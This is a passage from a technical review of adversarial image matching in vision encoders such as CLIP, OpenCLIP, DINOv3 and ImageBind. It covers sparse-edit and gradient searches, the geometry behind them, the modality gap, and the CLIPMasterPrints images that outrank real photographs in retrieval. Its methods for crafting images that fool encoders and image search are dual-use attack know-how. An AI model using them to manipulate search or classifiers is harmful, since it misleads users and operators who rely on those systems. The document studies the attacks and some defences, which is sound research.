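The starting canvas made more difference than anything else the group varied. From a black canvas, the intended prompt ranked first 35.3 per cent of the time on OpenCLIP with ImageNet, 19.6 per cent with Flickr30k, and 69.4 per cent on DINOv3. These rates were lower than from a white canvas because the search found fewer useful edits. A poor starting score can't explain the difference, since the black canvas had a slightly higher cosine with the ImageNet prompts than the white one before any edits (0.189 and 0.176).

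Sparse editing achieved almost nothing when it started from a canvas of random pixels. On OpenCLIP, the cosine with the class prompt rose from 0.156 to 0.165, and the intended prompt ranked first 0.1 per cent of the time, the same as by chance. On DINOv3, the cosine rose from −0.002 to 0.003. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the background, because the edits make up nearly all of the visible content on a plain canvas but compete with 150,000 other random values on a noisy one. They take this as evidence for a narrower claim than "random noise can mean anything".

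This seems to contradict the gradient experiments. Salman and colleagues matched photographs from a random start on ImageBind, whose image encoder comes from OpenCLIP. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give clearer evidence in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started from uniform random pixels and followed the gradient of the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and a text prompt's embedding in CLIP's ViT-B/32, clipping the pixels to the permitted range after each step. They stopped when the cosine reached 0.6, an angle of 53°.

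That is a far better match than photographs achieve. In the paper's measurements, real images scored about 0.3 with simple prompts, and unadjusted white noise scored about 0.25. The finished images still look like noise. The search even worked for the prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", which no photograph depicts.

The two sets of results are compatible, because a failed search doesn't show that no matching image exists. Gradient search finds images that look like noise and match a caption, while single-channel edits do not. The random-start control shows only that randomly sampled noise doesn't match a chosen caption after a few dozen edits. Nobody has yet run both searches from the same random images on the same encoder, but the gradient results cover encoders from both the original CLIP and OpenCLIP.

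Part of the difference is that a gradient step changes every channel at once, so it gains about 388 (√150,528) times as much as a typical single-channel edit of the same total length, even when that edit goes in the right direction. Similarly, Salman and colleagues found that ImageBind's embedding moved about 100 times as fast along the directions their gradient search took as along random directions.

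That handicap applies to a white canvas too, so it can't be the whole explanation. The search from random pixels failed mainly because it found so few useful edits. On OpenCLIP, the program kept only about 45 of its 50,000 proposals, a tenth as many as from a white canvas. Each kept edit also raised the cosine by less, about 0.0002 on average compared with 0.00035 from white.

That is surprising. If the encoder responds roughly linearly to a random change to one channel of a noise image, the change should be about as likely to help as to hurt, so about half of the proposals should have passed. Perhaps the response isn't linear at that scale, or perhaps most gains were so small that rounding in the network's arithmetic hid them. Repeating the run at higher numerical precision would show whether rounding matters.

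Earlier results on classifiers also suggest that the failure comes from the search. In *SPOOF*, Gupta and colleagues found that a random canvas was again the worst starting point, but single-channel edits still reached high confidence from it, most easily on a ViT-B/16 classifier. Black worked better than white there, whereas white worked better on OpenCLIP and DINOv3, so white has no general advantage.

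They also repeated an evolutionary search from random pixels that Nguyen and colleagues had run on AlexNet with little success. With about 8,000 trials per class, as in the original search, the median confidence was 25.9 per cent, close to the earlier result. With 50,000 trials per class and a larger population, it was 99.9 per cent, although the network had the same design and the images were still dense noise. The network's apparent resistance in the original search was mostly due to too few trials.

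### What DINOv3 adds

The sparse-edit search also worked on DINOv3, where it put the intended class first for 85.8 per cent of the targets. Unlike CLIP, DINOv3 learns from raw images without captions, and any alignment with text is a separate, later step (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025, *DINOv3*). This suggests that the effect doesn't depend on training with captions, which leave out most of what a photograph shows and might lead an encoder to ignore the rest.

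The effect therefore doesn't require joint training on images and text. It doesn't require the modality gap either, because both the canvas and the targets in the DINOv3 experiment are images. Salman and colleagues showed example pictures for encoders trained without captions, and this experiment adds success rates for 1,000 targets. All four candidate explanations could apply to DINOv3 as well as to CLIP, so this result is not evidence for one over another.

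The effect also appears at three sizes of DINOv3, although it weakens as the model grows. The intended class came first for 96.5 per cent of targets on the small model, 85.8 per cent on the base model and 72.5 per cent on the large one. The large model had a higher median cosine than the base model (0.689 against 0.637), but a larger minority of its targets failed badly, and the mean rank rose from 8.5 to 23.6. The three sizes are not independent cases. Siméoni and colleagues made them all by distillation, training each to imitate a single model with 7 billion parameters, so they may have inherited the same weaknesses.

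DINOv3 was easier to steer towards an image target than OpenCLIP, where the intended ImageNet target came first only 27.8 per cent of the time. A likely reason is that an unedited white canvas has a cosine of about −0.04 with the class averages on DINOv3, compared with 0.312 with the ImageNet image targets on OpenCLIP. With less similarity common to all images, an edit that moves the canvas towards one class is less likely to move it towards the other 999 as well.

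## Mathematical reasons why matching images exist and look like noise

An encoder that reduces 150,528 pixel values to 1,024 embedding numbers has to give many different images the same embedding. This explains why there are many matches once one exists. It doesn't show that an image resembling noise can have a photograph's embedding, or explain why a small change to the pixels is enough. The answers depend on how steeply the embedding changes as the pixels change in different directions, and on which embeddings the encoder can produce.

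### Counting dimensions

At any image, the Jacobian has 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns. Its rank is at most 1,024, so its null space contains at least 149,504 independent directions. For CLIP models with 512 embedding numbers, the minimum is 150,016. A small step in any of these directions leaves the embedding unchanged to first order, meaning that any remaining change shrinks faster than the step does. Scaling embeddings to length 1 raises these minimums by one, because the embedding can then no longer move towards or away from the origin.

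A toy encoder with four pixels, each between 0 and 1, and two outputs, $p_1+p_3$ and $p_2+p_4$, works the same way. The images (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2, 1.0, 0.0) both give (1.8, 0.2). They differ by (−0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1), which lies in the null space because raising one pixel of a pair and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change either sum.

The toy encoder has the same null space everywhere. In a real encoder the null directions change with the image, so a method that moves far from the starting image while holding the output constant has to recompute them along the way. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) does this for image classifiers. The method starts at a source image and moves toward a very different target image. At each step it takes the difference between the current image and the target, removes the part that lies along the gradient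 of the classifier's confidence, and moves along the rest. A small correction then keeps the confidence high. The aim is a path that ends close to the target image while the classifier still assigns the source's class with high confidence at every point.

Confidence is a single number, so holding it fixed on that walk rules out only one direction per step. Holding a whole embedding fixed would rule out about 1,024, which still leaves more than 99 per cent of the directions in pixel space. Salman and colleagues show an example of such a path for ImageBind, built with their matching search.

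Counting dimensions still can't prove that a noise image has a given embedding. In the toy encoder, no image gives the output (2.5, 0), and only the image (1, 0, 1, 0) gives (2, 0). The null space has two dimensions, but every step along it from that image pushes a pixel out of range.

Suppose a second invented encoder has 1,024 outputs, one of which is the average squared difference between neighbouring pixel values. This output averages 1/6 for random pixels and is far smaller for most photographs. Random-looking static can therefore never match a smooth photograph, even though the encoder has just as large a null space as any other. Since the dimension count doesn't determine whether noise can match a photograph, the explanation has to come from what CLIP-style encoders compute.

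### Steep and flat directions

Salman and colleagues computed the full Jacobian of ImageBind's image encoder at individual photographs and split it by singular value decomposition,

$$J = U \Sigma V^{\mathsf T}.$$

The columns of $V$ are 1,024 perpendicular directions in pixel space. The matching entries of $\Sigma$, the singular values, are the distances the embedding moves per unit of pixel distance along each direction. Pixel distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all channels. A few singular values were much larger than the rest.

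The group also measured sensitivity directly by moving a photograph a short way along a chosen direction and recording how fast the embedding changed. Along the columns of $V$, the measured rates agreed with the singular values, so a linear model describes the encoder well over short distances. They then repeated the measurement along random directions, 10,000 random directions within the null space, and the directions their gradient search took. The embedding changed about 100 times as fast along the search directions as along random ones, and about 10,000 times as fast as along null ones. The rates along null directions were small but not exactly zero, as expected from a nonlinear encoder and rounded arithmetic.

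The factor of 100 suggests that a few large singular values dominate the Jacobian. For a random direction, the average squared sensitivity is the sum of the squared singular values divided by 150,528. If all 1,024 singular values were equal, the encoder would be only about 12 times as sensitive to a direction in the Jacobian's row space as to a random one. With a ratio of 100, the sum of the squares is only about 15 times the squared sensitivity along the search's direction. This estimate is rough because the published ratio is only an order of magnitude and the Jacobian changes during a search, but it fits the published plots, which show a few dominant singular values.

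Such an uneven Jacobian helps explain why matching takes thousands of steps. In the linear model, each step multiplies the embedding error along the $i$-th output direction by $1 - \eta s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is the singular value and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Error along a direction with a tenth of the largest singular value therefore shrinks about 100 times as slowly. The search quickly reduces the error along directions with large singular values and spends most of its steps on the rest.

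In their companion study, Salman and colleagues used the same linear model to work out why random noise does so little. Suppose that an encoder has to choose between two captions with embeddings $a$ and $b$. Its margin in favour of $a$ is $f(x)\cdot(a-b)$. Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every channel leaves the average margin alone and gives it a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\,\lVert J^{\mathsf T}(a-b)\rVert .$$

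The classification stays the same as long as the margin is several times this size. In the linear model, a change with the same pixel length as typical noise, but pointed entirely along $-J^{\mathsf T}(a-b)$, lowers the margin by √150,528, or about 388, of those standard deviations. The linear model can't hold for a shift that large, but even a small fraction of it would change most classifications. The same encoder can therefore classify a photograph correctly under heavy visible noise and still misclassify it after an invisible change found by a search.

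The companion study also reports that the Jacobian's singular values differ clearly between an original photograph and its matched version. It suggests that this difference might explain why matched images lose their match under much weaker noise than originals tolerate, though the group had not established the mechanism.

### The piecewise-linear argument and CLIP's activation function

Salman and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the input space contains large piecewise linear subspaces on which very different images share an embedding. They base this on transformers using ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network built only from linear maps and ReLU is exactly linear within each region where the same units are active. They also cite a 2019 result by Hanin and Rolnick that deep ReLU networks have surprisingly few such regions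 in practice.

CLIP doesn't use ReLU in its vision transformers. OpenAI's released code uses $x/(1+e^{-1.702x})$, a smooth approximation of GELU. OpenCLIP's ViT-H, on which ImageBind's image encoder is based, uses GELU itself. Both functions curve everywhere around zero, so these encoders have no regions with fixed active units. Even with ReLU, a transformer wouldn't be piecewise linear, because its attention weights come from a softmax, as Salman and colleagues acknowledge, and its layer normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on the input.

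The correction changes the geometry but leaves the conclusion mostly intact. For a smooth function, the implicit function theorem guarantees that wherever the Jacobian has full rank, the images with exactly the same embedding form a smooth surface with one dimension for each null direction. The surface is curved, so moving in a straight line along a null direction gradually leaves it. The search still works because, as before, it needs only a useful slope at each step. The agreement between measured rates and singular values is also direct evidence, whatever the activation function, that the encoder is nearly linear over short distances.

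In their discussion, they offer a more speculative root cause, that transformers don't require two images to line up spatially to have similar embeddings. They suggest that adding components sensitive to spatial alignment could reduce the problem, but they don't report testing this. Sabour and colleagues had already matched internal activations in CaffeNet, a convolutional network, so a cause specific to transformers can't be the general explanation.

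### A pixel budget

Simple arithmetic shows how sensitive an encoder has to be for an invisible change to an image to produce a match. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from an actual search.

A plain white canvas has a cosine of about 0.31 with an ImageNet photograph on OpenCLIP. If a starting image has that cosine with the target, the distance between their embeddings is √(2 − 2 × 0.31), or about 1.17. Changing every channel value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, gives a total pixel distance of √150,528/255, or about 1.52. For this change to close the gap, the encoder needs an average sensitivity of 1.17/1.52, or about 0.77, in the direction of the change.

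That figure is for a straight line, whereas the embedding has to stay on the sphere. The shortest path along its surface is about 1.26 units, which raises the required sensitivity to 0.83. The budget also assumes that every channel can move in whichever direction helps, but a white canvas can only get darker.

Small changes at every pixel have a large combined effect because the search makes all their contributions point towards the target. Each channel needs to contribute only about 8 millionths of a unit, and the 150,528 contributions add up to 1.17. If the signs of the same changes were random, the contributions would mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.003.

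Actual searches used somewhat larger changes. The root-mean-square change of up to 0.7 per cent in *Unaligning Everything* is a pixel distance of up to about 2.7. Salman and colleagues give 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the upper limit for the average change in a typical ImageBind run. If every channel changed by that much, the pixel distance would be about 11.6, and an average sensitivity of 0.1 would be enough. An image has so many channels that a barely visible change can still be a large distance in pixel space, so the encoder doesn't need to be extraordinarily steep.

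### The exact null space of the patch layer

The first layer of a vision transformer is linear. It multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a fixed matrix, so any pattern in the null space of that matrix disappears before reaching the rest of the network. Unlike the null space of the Jacobian, this one is the same for every image and applies to changes of any size that keep the pixels within range.

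Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024) computed its dimension for several standard pre-trained vision transformers in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*. The table below includes three of these models. The last column is the dimension multiplied by the number of patches in a 224 × 224 image.

| Model | Pixel values per patch | Numbers after the patch layer | Null dimensions per patch | Null dimensions per image |
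|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 3,072 | 768 | 2,304 | 112,896 |
| ViT-B/16 | 768 | 768 | 2 | 392 |
| ViT-L/16 | 768 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 |

In ViT-B/32, three-quarters of the dimensions of pixel space have no effect on the output. Liu and colleagues add visible noise from this kind of null space to a photograph, and the model's predictions for the noisy and clean versions are identical.

These models aren't CLIP, but the first row also applies to CLIP's ViT-B/32, because any matrix that maps 3,072 numbers to 768 has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions. The count of 2 for ViT-B/16 depends on the trained weights, so CLIP's version could have a slightly different number. When a patch has fewer pixel values than the layer has outputs, the null space can be empty but doesn't have to be, because a matrix of any shape can have redundant columns. Liu and colleagues state that it must be empty,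 which is too strong, but they did measure zero dimensions for ViT-L/16. The patches of ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 have only 588 pixel values each, fewer than the layer's outputs, so their shapes don't force a null space either.

This null space is not the general cause of matching images, because the effect doesn't vanish or weaken greatly in encoders where the null space is empty or nearly so. Gupta and colleagues obtained their main results on such encoders, ViT-B/16 models, and the gradient searches on ImageBind used another, a ViT-H/14. On OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32, which has a huge null space, Gupta and colleagues' images ranked first slightly less often.

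Adding noise from the patch layer's null space also can't, even in principle, move an embedding towards a new target. Adding it to a photograph of a spaniel preserves the spaniel's embedding exactly, but the picture still contains everything in the photograph that the patch layer responds to. Adding the same noise to static leaves the embedding of static. Null-space noise can disguise an existing match or produce many more matching images from it.

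Liu and colleagues then looked for something similar deeper in the network. They optimised a single noise vector, added after the patch layer, to be large while barely changing the model's output across about 9,500 Imagenette photographs. They found vectors that approximately met this condition and used such noise as extra training data to enlarge the set of changes that the model ignores. The fine-tuned models resisted adversarial changes better, which is some evidence that a large null space is not itself the weakness. The set of matching images is large because the output barely changes in some directions, but a small change to an image can reach that set because the output changes rapidly in others.

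### Whether an encoder can produce every embedding

A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. If CLIP's image encoder were surjective onto the unit sphere, every photograph's embedding, and every caption's, would have an input that produces it. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves surjectivity results for common building blocks of neural networks. These results hold for all possible weights, or for all except a set of zero volume, rather than only for particular trained models.

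The central theorem concerns a layer with a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output, and pre-layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before the layer processes it:

$$g(x) = h(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + x .$$

Here $h$ is any continuous function. The normalisation LN subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their spread, and applies a learned scale and shift. However long $x$ is, LN($x$) stays within a fixed distance of the origin, so the length of $h(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ never exceeds some constant $M$.

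To show that some input gives a chosen output $y$, define $F(x) = y - h(\mathrm{LN}(x))$. The length of $F(x)$ is at most $\lVert y\rVert + M$, so $F$ maps a ball of radius $\lVert y\rVert + M + 1$ into itself. Every continuous map from a ball to itself has a fixed point, by Brouwer's theorem, so some $x$ satisfies $x = y - h(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, which rearranges to $g(x) = y$. In one dimension, the same result follows from the intermediate value theorem, because $x$ plus a bounded continuous function goes from minus infinity to plus infinity and takes every value in between.

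The results for other components are mixed.

| Component | Surjective? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any continuous layer with pre-layer normalisation and a residual connection | Yes | The residual term can grow without limit while the other term stays bounded |
| Linear attention (the Retention layer) | For almost all weights | Its output grows without limit with its input, and reversing the input reverses the output |
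| Softmax attention alone | Not in general | With some weights, a growing vector loses its share of attention faster than it grows |
| Two-layer ReLU or GELU network alone | Not in general | If all the weights into one output are positive, that output has a lower limit |

"Not in general" means the property fails for a set of weights with positive volume, but it may still hold for a particular trained layer.

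CLIP's vision transformers are stacks of blocks of the kind in the first row, and a chain of surjective functions is surjective. However, the theorem covers only the step from one full set of vectors to another of the same size, when all the input vectors can take any value, so it doesn't show that the encoder can produce any embedding. The input vectors in an image encoder are restricted because pixel values lie between 0 and 1, whereas the proof may need an input anywhere in a large ball. Radford and colleagues also placed an extra normalisation before the first block, so the vectors entering it would be bounded even if the pixels weren't.

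The class token causes a further difficulty. The embedding comes from this token alone, and it enters the first block with the same value for every image. Each block then adds a vector of limited size to it, so its final value stays within a bounded region whatever the pixels are. The encoder therefore can't produce every possible class-token vector. Jiang and Haghtalab use the same reasoning to show that a transformer can't produce every possible pair of outputs when it has to take its first output as its next input. However, CLIP keeps only the direction of the projected vector, and a bounded region can still contain vectors in every direction. The theorem doesn't establish whether this region does.

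Having fewer outputs than inputs is not an obstacle in itself, because it leaves more freedom in choosing an input that reaches a given target. But Jiang and Haghtalab mostly treat functions with equal numbers of inputs and outputs. A theorem for an encoder would also have to account for how the encoder selects one token, projects it and scales the result to length 1.

Their section on vision models concerns image generators, not the embedding that an encoder gives to a noisy picture, so it doesn't fill this gap. A diffusion model turns an array of Gaussian noise into a picture through a series of updates, each adding a computed correction to the current array. In the deterministic version, each update has the form of $g$, the noise may take any value, and the output is the same size as the input. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that almost every such model can generate any image from some starting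 noise.

Even a complete theorem would only establish that an input exists. Jiang and Haghtalab stress that finding it may be intractable in the worst case, although attackers often succeed in practice. By choosing GPT-2's input vectors directly instead of choosing words, they made the language model produce a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published years after the model was trained. They also note that training tends to leave some output directions with small singular values, and that reaching those directions may take very large or unusual inputs. An image encoder can't receive very large inputs if its pixel values are bounded.

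For CLIP-style encoders, the searches are better evidence than the theorem is that matching images exist. The ImageBind searches on Imagenette all reached their targets starting from photographs, and other searches on ImageBind and CLIP have done so starting from random pixels. These results prove that matching images exist for the targets researchers tried. They don't establish whether any image matches an embedding far from those of all photographs and captions, but fooling an image search doesn't require such a match.

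### Why most matching images should look like noise

According to the volume argument, nearly all 224 × 224 images whose embeddings are close to a given photograph's look like noise. This is because nearly all possible images look like noise, and the embedding has too few numbers to single out those that don't.

A rough calculation shows that smooth images are a tiny fraction of all possible images. Pairing each colour value with the one beside it gives 75,264 pairs. In many photographs, most neighbouring values are similar, so an image counts as smooth here if the values differ by less than 0.1 in at least 90 per cent of the pairs. Two random values between 0 and 1 are that close with probability 0.19. By a standard bound on such counts, the chance that a random image is smooth is less than one in 10³⁸⁰⁰⁰.

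Matching an embedding is a much weaker condition than being smooth. Suppose that a random image had a one-in-a-million chance of matching each of the 1,024 embedding numbers, and that these chances multiplied. The chance of matching all of them would be one in 10⁶¹⁴⁴, which is still more than 10³¹⁰⁰⁰ times the share of images that are smooth. Even if every smooth image matched the target, noisy matches would vastly outnumber them.

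The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and the argument fails if the encoder never maps noise near the target, as with the encoder that has an output for smoothness. The searches from random pixels found noisy matches, which rules out that case for the encoders and targets involved. Because an encoder is continuous, every image close enough to a matching noise image also matches, so noisy matches occupy some positive volume. Nobody appears to have measured that volume for CLIP or a comparable encoder, so the volume argument remains a plausible estimate.

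The nearest measurement comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*. They studied small networks that output a single number to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They aimed to compute a histogram of that number over all possible greyscale images of the networks' input size, rather than only real digits.

Drawing images at random would almost never produce the rare outputs, so the program uses a method adapted from statistical physics. It keeps a running estimate of how many images fall in each range of outputs. It uses the network's gradient to propose changes to the current image, and tends to accept a change that leads to a range with a lower estimated count. After it has visited all the ranges about equally often, the running estimates give the histogram. On a toy problem small enough to count every image, the histogram agreed with the full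 count.

In both a simple convolutional network and a ResNet, most possible images gave very negative outputs, and the vast majority of those were unrecognisable. When Liu and colleagues looked only at the outputs that real digits typically produce, unrecognisable images still far outnumbered recognisable ones. The background darkness of the representative images also followed a pattern as the output rose, and the group speculates that the networks relied on this cue instead of the digit's shape.

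This supports the volume argument in the only setting where it has been tested, but that setting is easy because matching one output number is a far weaker requirement than matching a whole embedding. Training a network to separate two digits also does little to make its output sensible on other images. In principle, the same sampler could be applied to CLIP by using the cosine similarity with a chosen target as the single output. However, the images would be much larger, and the sampler would have to find ones with cosines that almost no random image has.

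Volume also doesn't determine which matching image a search finds. A gradient search ends near its starting image, so one that starts from a photograph of a cat finds one of the comparatively rare matches that look like a cat. The sparse-edit search by Gupta and colleagues found almost no matches when it started from random pixels, even though, by the volume argument, most matches look like random pixels.

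## How images and texts are arranged in the joint space

On OpenCLIP, sparse edits matched target captions far more reliably than target photographs. Counting dimensions and volumes can't explain this difference because it treats every target alike. The difference probably arises because training places photographs and captions in separate regions of the joint space. Even a good photograph therefore lies far from its own caption, and an image unlike any in the training data can lie closer.

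### The size of the modality gap

Write $x_i$ for the embeddings of $n$ images and $y_i$ for those of their captions, all of length 1. Liang and colleagues define the modality gap as the difference between the two means:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i .$$

In CLIP, $\Delta$ has length 0.82 on 5,000 MS-COCO image-caption pairs. The image and caption embeddings don't overlap. Levi and Gilboa separated every MS-COCO image from every caption with a straight line, using only two of the 512 embedding coordinates.

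The gap determines the average cosine between unrelated photographs and captions. For a large set, the squared length of the mean embedding is the average cosine between its members, which is 0.47 for photographs and 0.51 for captions. The two means are 0.82 apart, and the square of that distance equals 0.47 + 0.51 minus twice their dot product, so the dot product is about 0.15. This is also the average cosine over all image–caption pairs, almost all of which are unrelated. A photograph and its own caption typically have a cosine of about 0.3.

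The gap accounts for slightly less than half of the squared distance between a photograph and its caption. At a cosine of 0.3, the squared distance is 1.4. Averaged over many pairs, it is exactly the sum of the squared gap, 0.67, and the squared distance that would remain if the two means coincided, 0.73. If the gap were the only difference, the cosine would be about 0.66. The remainder presumably includes everything that a photograph shows and its caption leaves out.

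### Why the two encoders stay apart

Liang and colleagues trace the gap to the state of the encoders before training. Each nonlinear layer with random weights tends to make the vectors for different inputs more alike. They prove this for ReLU layers under mild conditions. Two random sigmoid layers raised the average cosine to 0.99, while purely linear networks showed little of this effect. An untrained encoder therefore maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, whose direction depends on the random weights. When the group initialised one model 25 times, the same data landed in 25 distinct cones, so two encoders start out with their outputs in different parts of the space.

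Training doesn't close the gap between images and captions. Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's image and caption embeddings towards each other along $\Delta$ and found that the contrastive loss was lowest at the original distance. At higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss. In a simulation with six pairs on a three-dimensional sphere, the loss was lower with a gap only when two of the pairs were mismatched.

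They also trained two models from scratch on MS-COCO. In the first, which had an ordinary initialization, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 during training. In the second, they rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings before training, which cut the gap to 0.04. Training then widened it to 0.75. So training can create a gap, but the initialization affects its size.

A toy calculation shows why temperature and mismatched pairs matter. Take unit vectors $u$ for an image and $v$ for a caption. Give every image an extra coordinate $a$ and every caption an extra coordinate $-a$, and shrink the other coordinates to keep the length at 1. The dot product becomes

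$$(1-a^2)\,u\cdot v - a^2 .$$

The constant $-a^2$ cancels in the loss. The factor $1-a^2$ acts like a rise in temperature from $\tau$ to $\tau/(1-a^2)$, so a gap of 0.82 made in this way would raise CLIP's effective temperature from 1/100 to about 1/83. A higher temperature makes the model less confident. This lowers the loss if some pairs are mismatched, because confident errors add a lot to the loss, and raises it if every pair is easy to match.

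In this toy model, giving images and captions the same extra coordinate would soften the scores just as much. The loss would then favour an offset from the origin, but not specifically a gap between images and captions. The initial cones could determine whether the image and caption offsets agree.

That explanation is incomplete, because encoders that start together can also drift apart. In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder, aligned the two at the start, and used identical images as pairs. After 1,200 epochs on 2,048 images, the loss was zero, yet a linear classifier separated the two encoders' outputs perfectly. They conclude that the contrastive loss itself creates the gap. However, the gap in this experiment was small. On their measure, the centres of the two sets of outputs ended 0.06 apart, compared with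 0.66 for a CLIP model that they fine-tuned on photographs and captions with the ordinary loss.

Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, gave two small vision transformers identical initial weights and trained them on altered copies of handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the two models' embeddings overlapped at first but separated almost immediately. The researchers attribute this to the loss comparing images only with captions, never with other images, so that moving the two groups apart lowers the similarity of false pairs. But it also lowers the similarity of true pairs, and if both fall equally, the loss doesn't change. When they mixed comparisons within each modality into the loss, the gap shrank even at low temperatures and classification improved on all their benchmarks, which supports their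 explanation better than the argument about false pairs does.

Levi and Gilboa argue that the gap is useful. A photograph of a common scene fits many captions in a batch, but the loss counts all but one as wrong. Placing common items near the mean of their modality reduces this penalty. But a common photograph can have an unusual caption, and the two then need different positions relative to the mean, which is possible if images and texts occupy separate regions. When Levi and Gilboa moved the image embeddings towards or away from the origin, the loss was lowest near the original position. This is weak evidence that CLIP needs the arrangement, because training had already adjusted everything else to it. The same objection applies to the shift test by Liang and colleagues.

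According to *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025), Schrodi and colleagues attribute the gap to an information bias in the training data, such as captions that omit details shown in the images. The experiment with identical images rules out this bias as the only cause, though the bias could help explain why CLIP's gap is so much larger. Researchers also disagree about whether to close the gap. The same 2025 paper notes that narrowing it after training can harm performance, but Fahim and colleagues and Mager and colleagues improved classification by changing the loss and training further.

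### Room above real photographs

Whatever its cause, the gap leaves room for an image to outscore photographs on their own captions. Let $m$ be the mean of all caption embeddings and write one caption as $y = m + \tilde y$, where $\tilde y$ is what distinguishes it from the others. An image with embedding $x$ scores

$$x\cdot y = x\cdot m + x\cdot\tilde y .$$

Only the second term depends on the caption. For an MS-COCO photograph and its own caption, each term contributes roughly 0.15.

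The geometry of the sphere allows the first term to exceed 0.15. A unit vector pointing along $m$ has an average cosine of √0.51, or about 0.71, with the captions. An image with that embedding would score higher than almost any photograph on the photograph's own caption, without depicting anything the caption describes. Training left photographs on the other side of the gap, but a pixel search can cross it. Salman and colleagues slightly altered photographs until they matched chosen texts on ImageBind, so the gap describes where ordinary images land and doesn't limit what the encoder can output.

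An item that lies near many queries is a hub. Some photographs are natural hubs, such as the everyday scenes that Levi and Gilboa find near the image mean. By the same calculation, a text embedding along the image mean would score about 0.69 with the average photograph, more than twice what a true caption scores. But finding such a text means choosing whole words or word fragments, which can't be adjusted gradually the way pixels can.

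This explanation accounts for the score but not the retrieval rank, because $x\cdot m$ is the same for all captions. With the sparse edits, the intended prompt ranks first among 1,000 in most cases. That requires a larger $x\cdot\tilde y$, and the gap doesn't explain how a few dots produce it.

### One image that outscores ten paintings

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, set out to exploit this room. They reasoned that if real images can align with their captions only up to a limit, an off-distribution image might align better with many captions at once. Their searches maximise the lowest score on a list of captions,

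$$\min_k \; x\cdot y_k ,$$

so that no caption falls behind. The first list held the titles and artists of ten famous artworks, including the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica*, and the target model was a ViT-L/14 that takes images of 336 × 336 pixels.

They used three search methods. The first runs gradient descent from random pixels for 1,000 steps and produces an image that resembles static. The second, which needs no access to the weights, evolves the 7,056 input numbers of an image decoder from the picture generator Stable Diffusion, scoring about 31 candidates in each of 18,000 rounds. The third starts from an existing picture and follows the gradient for 1,000 steps, keeping every colour value within 15 levels (out of 255) of the original.

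The artworks scored between 0.27 and 0.33 on their own titles. The static-like image scored 0.54 or 0.55 on all ten titles, and the altered picture scored 0.45 to 0.49. The evolved image scored about 0.33, which was higher than most of the artworks and equal to *Las Meninas* to two decimal places.

A sample of unadjusted noise scored 0.12 to 0.18 on the titles, sometimes more than an artwork scored on another artwork's title. With the prompt "Random noise image", it scored 0.28, about as much as an artwork with its own title. CLIP therefore placed the noise near a correct description, perhaps because the web includes some captioned pictures of noise. The search alone produced the high scores on artwork titles.

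The group repeated the test with 25 random ImageNet classes on the 224-pixel ViT-L/14. The table gives the share of validation photographs that scored lower against their own class names than a single image did. The last two columns show results after the group reduced the modality gap.

| Search | 25 targeted classes | Other 975 classes | Same image, reduced gap | New image, reduced gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
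| Gradient descent from random pixels | 99.92% | 87.3% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| Evolution through an image decoder | 97.92% | 74.02% | 1.28% | 38.64% |
| Limited changes to an existing picture | 99.76% | 88.63% | 1.92% | 44.64% |

The success on the other 975 classes is surprising, since the search never used their names. Freiberger and colleagues attribute it to these names being related in meaning to the ones the search did use. As evidence, they optimised images for half of the terms under a broad noun such as "dog" or "vegetable", and the images scored nearly as well on the other half.

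Raising the shared term $x\cdot m$ would also produce this result, because it raises the score of every caption. The prompt "Random noise image" helps separate the two explanations, since it was not among the search's targets and has little to do with artwork titles. The artworks scored 0.12 to 0.18 on it, while the three optimised images scored 0.22 to 0.27. Even the altered picture, which doesn't look like static, scored 0.22. At least part of the effect therefore seems to come from the images moving towards texts in general.

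It is also geometrically easy for an image to have a high average cosine with ten captions. If the average cosine between the captions were 0.51, as it is for MS-COCO captions, their mean would have length 0.75, and an image embedding pointing in the same direction as the mean would have an average cosine of 0.75 with the captions. In *FoCLIP*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) came close to that with the same ten titles, reaching an average of about 0.66. They started from a picture of sunflowers and took 50,000 steps, maximising the average score instead of the lowest, with a penalty for uneven scores.

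Images like this are a threat to search engines, which sort images by their similarity to a query. But they don't match any one caption if a match also requires a good retrieval rank. The static-like image ranks first for all ten titles, but its scores on them differ by only about 0.01, too little to single out any title.

### Reducing the gap, and detecting the images

To test whether the gap was responsible, Freiberger and colleagues shifted every image embedding by $-\lambda\Delta$ and every text embedding by $+\lambda\Delta$. They chose $\lambda = 0.25$ to preserve as much of CLIP's accuracy as possible. This shift halves the gap before the embeddings are rescaled to length 1. The existing images then rarely outscored photographs, but new images found by searching against the shifted model still outscored 39 to 63 per cent of the photographs.

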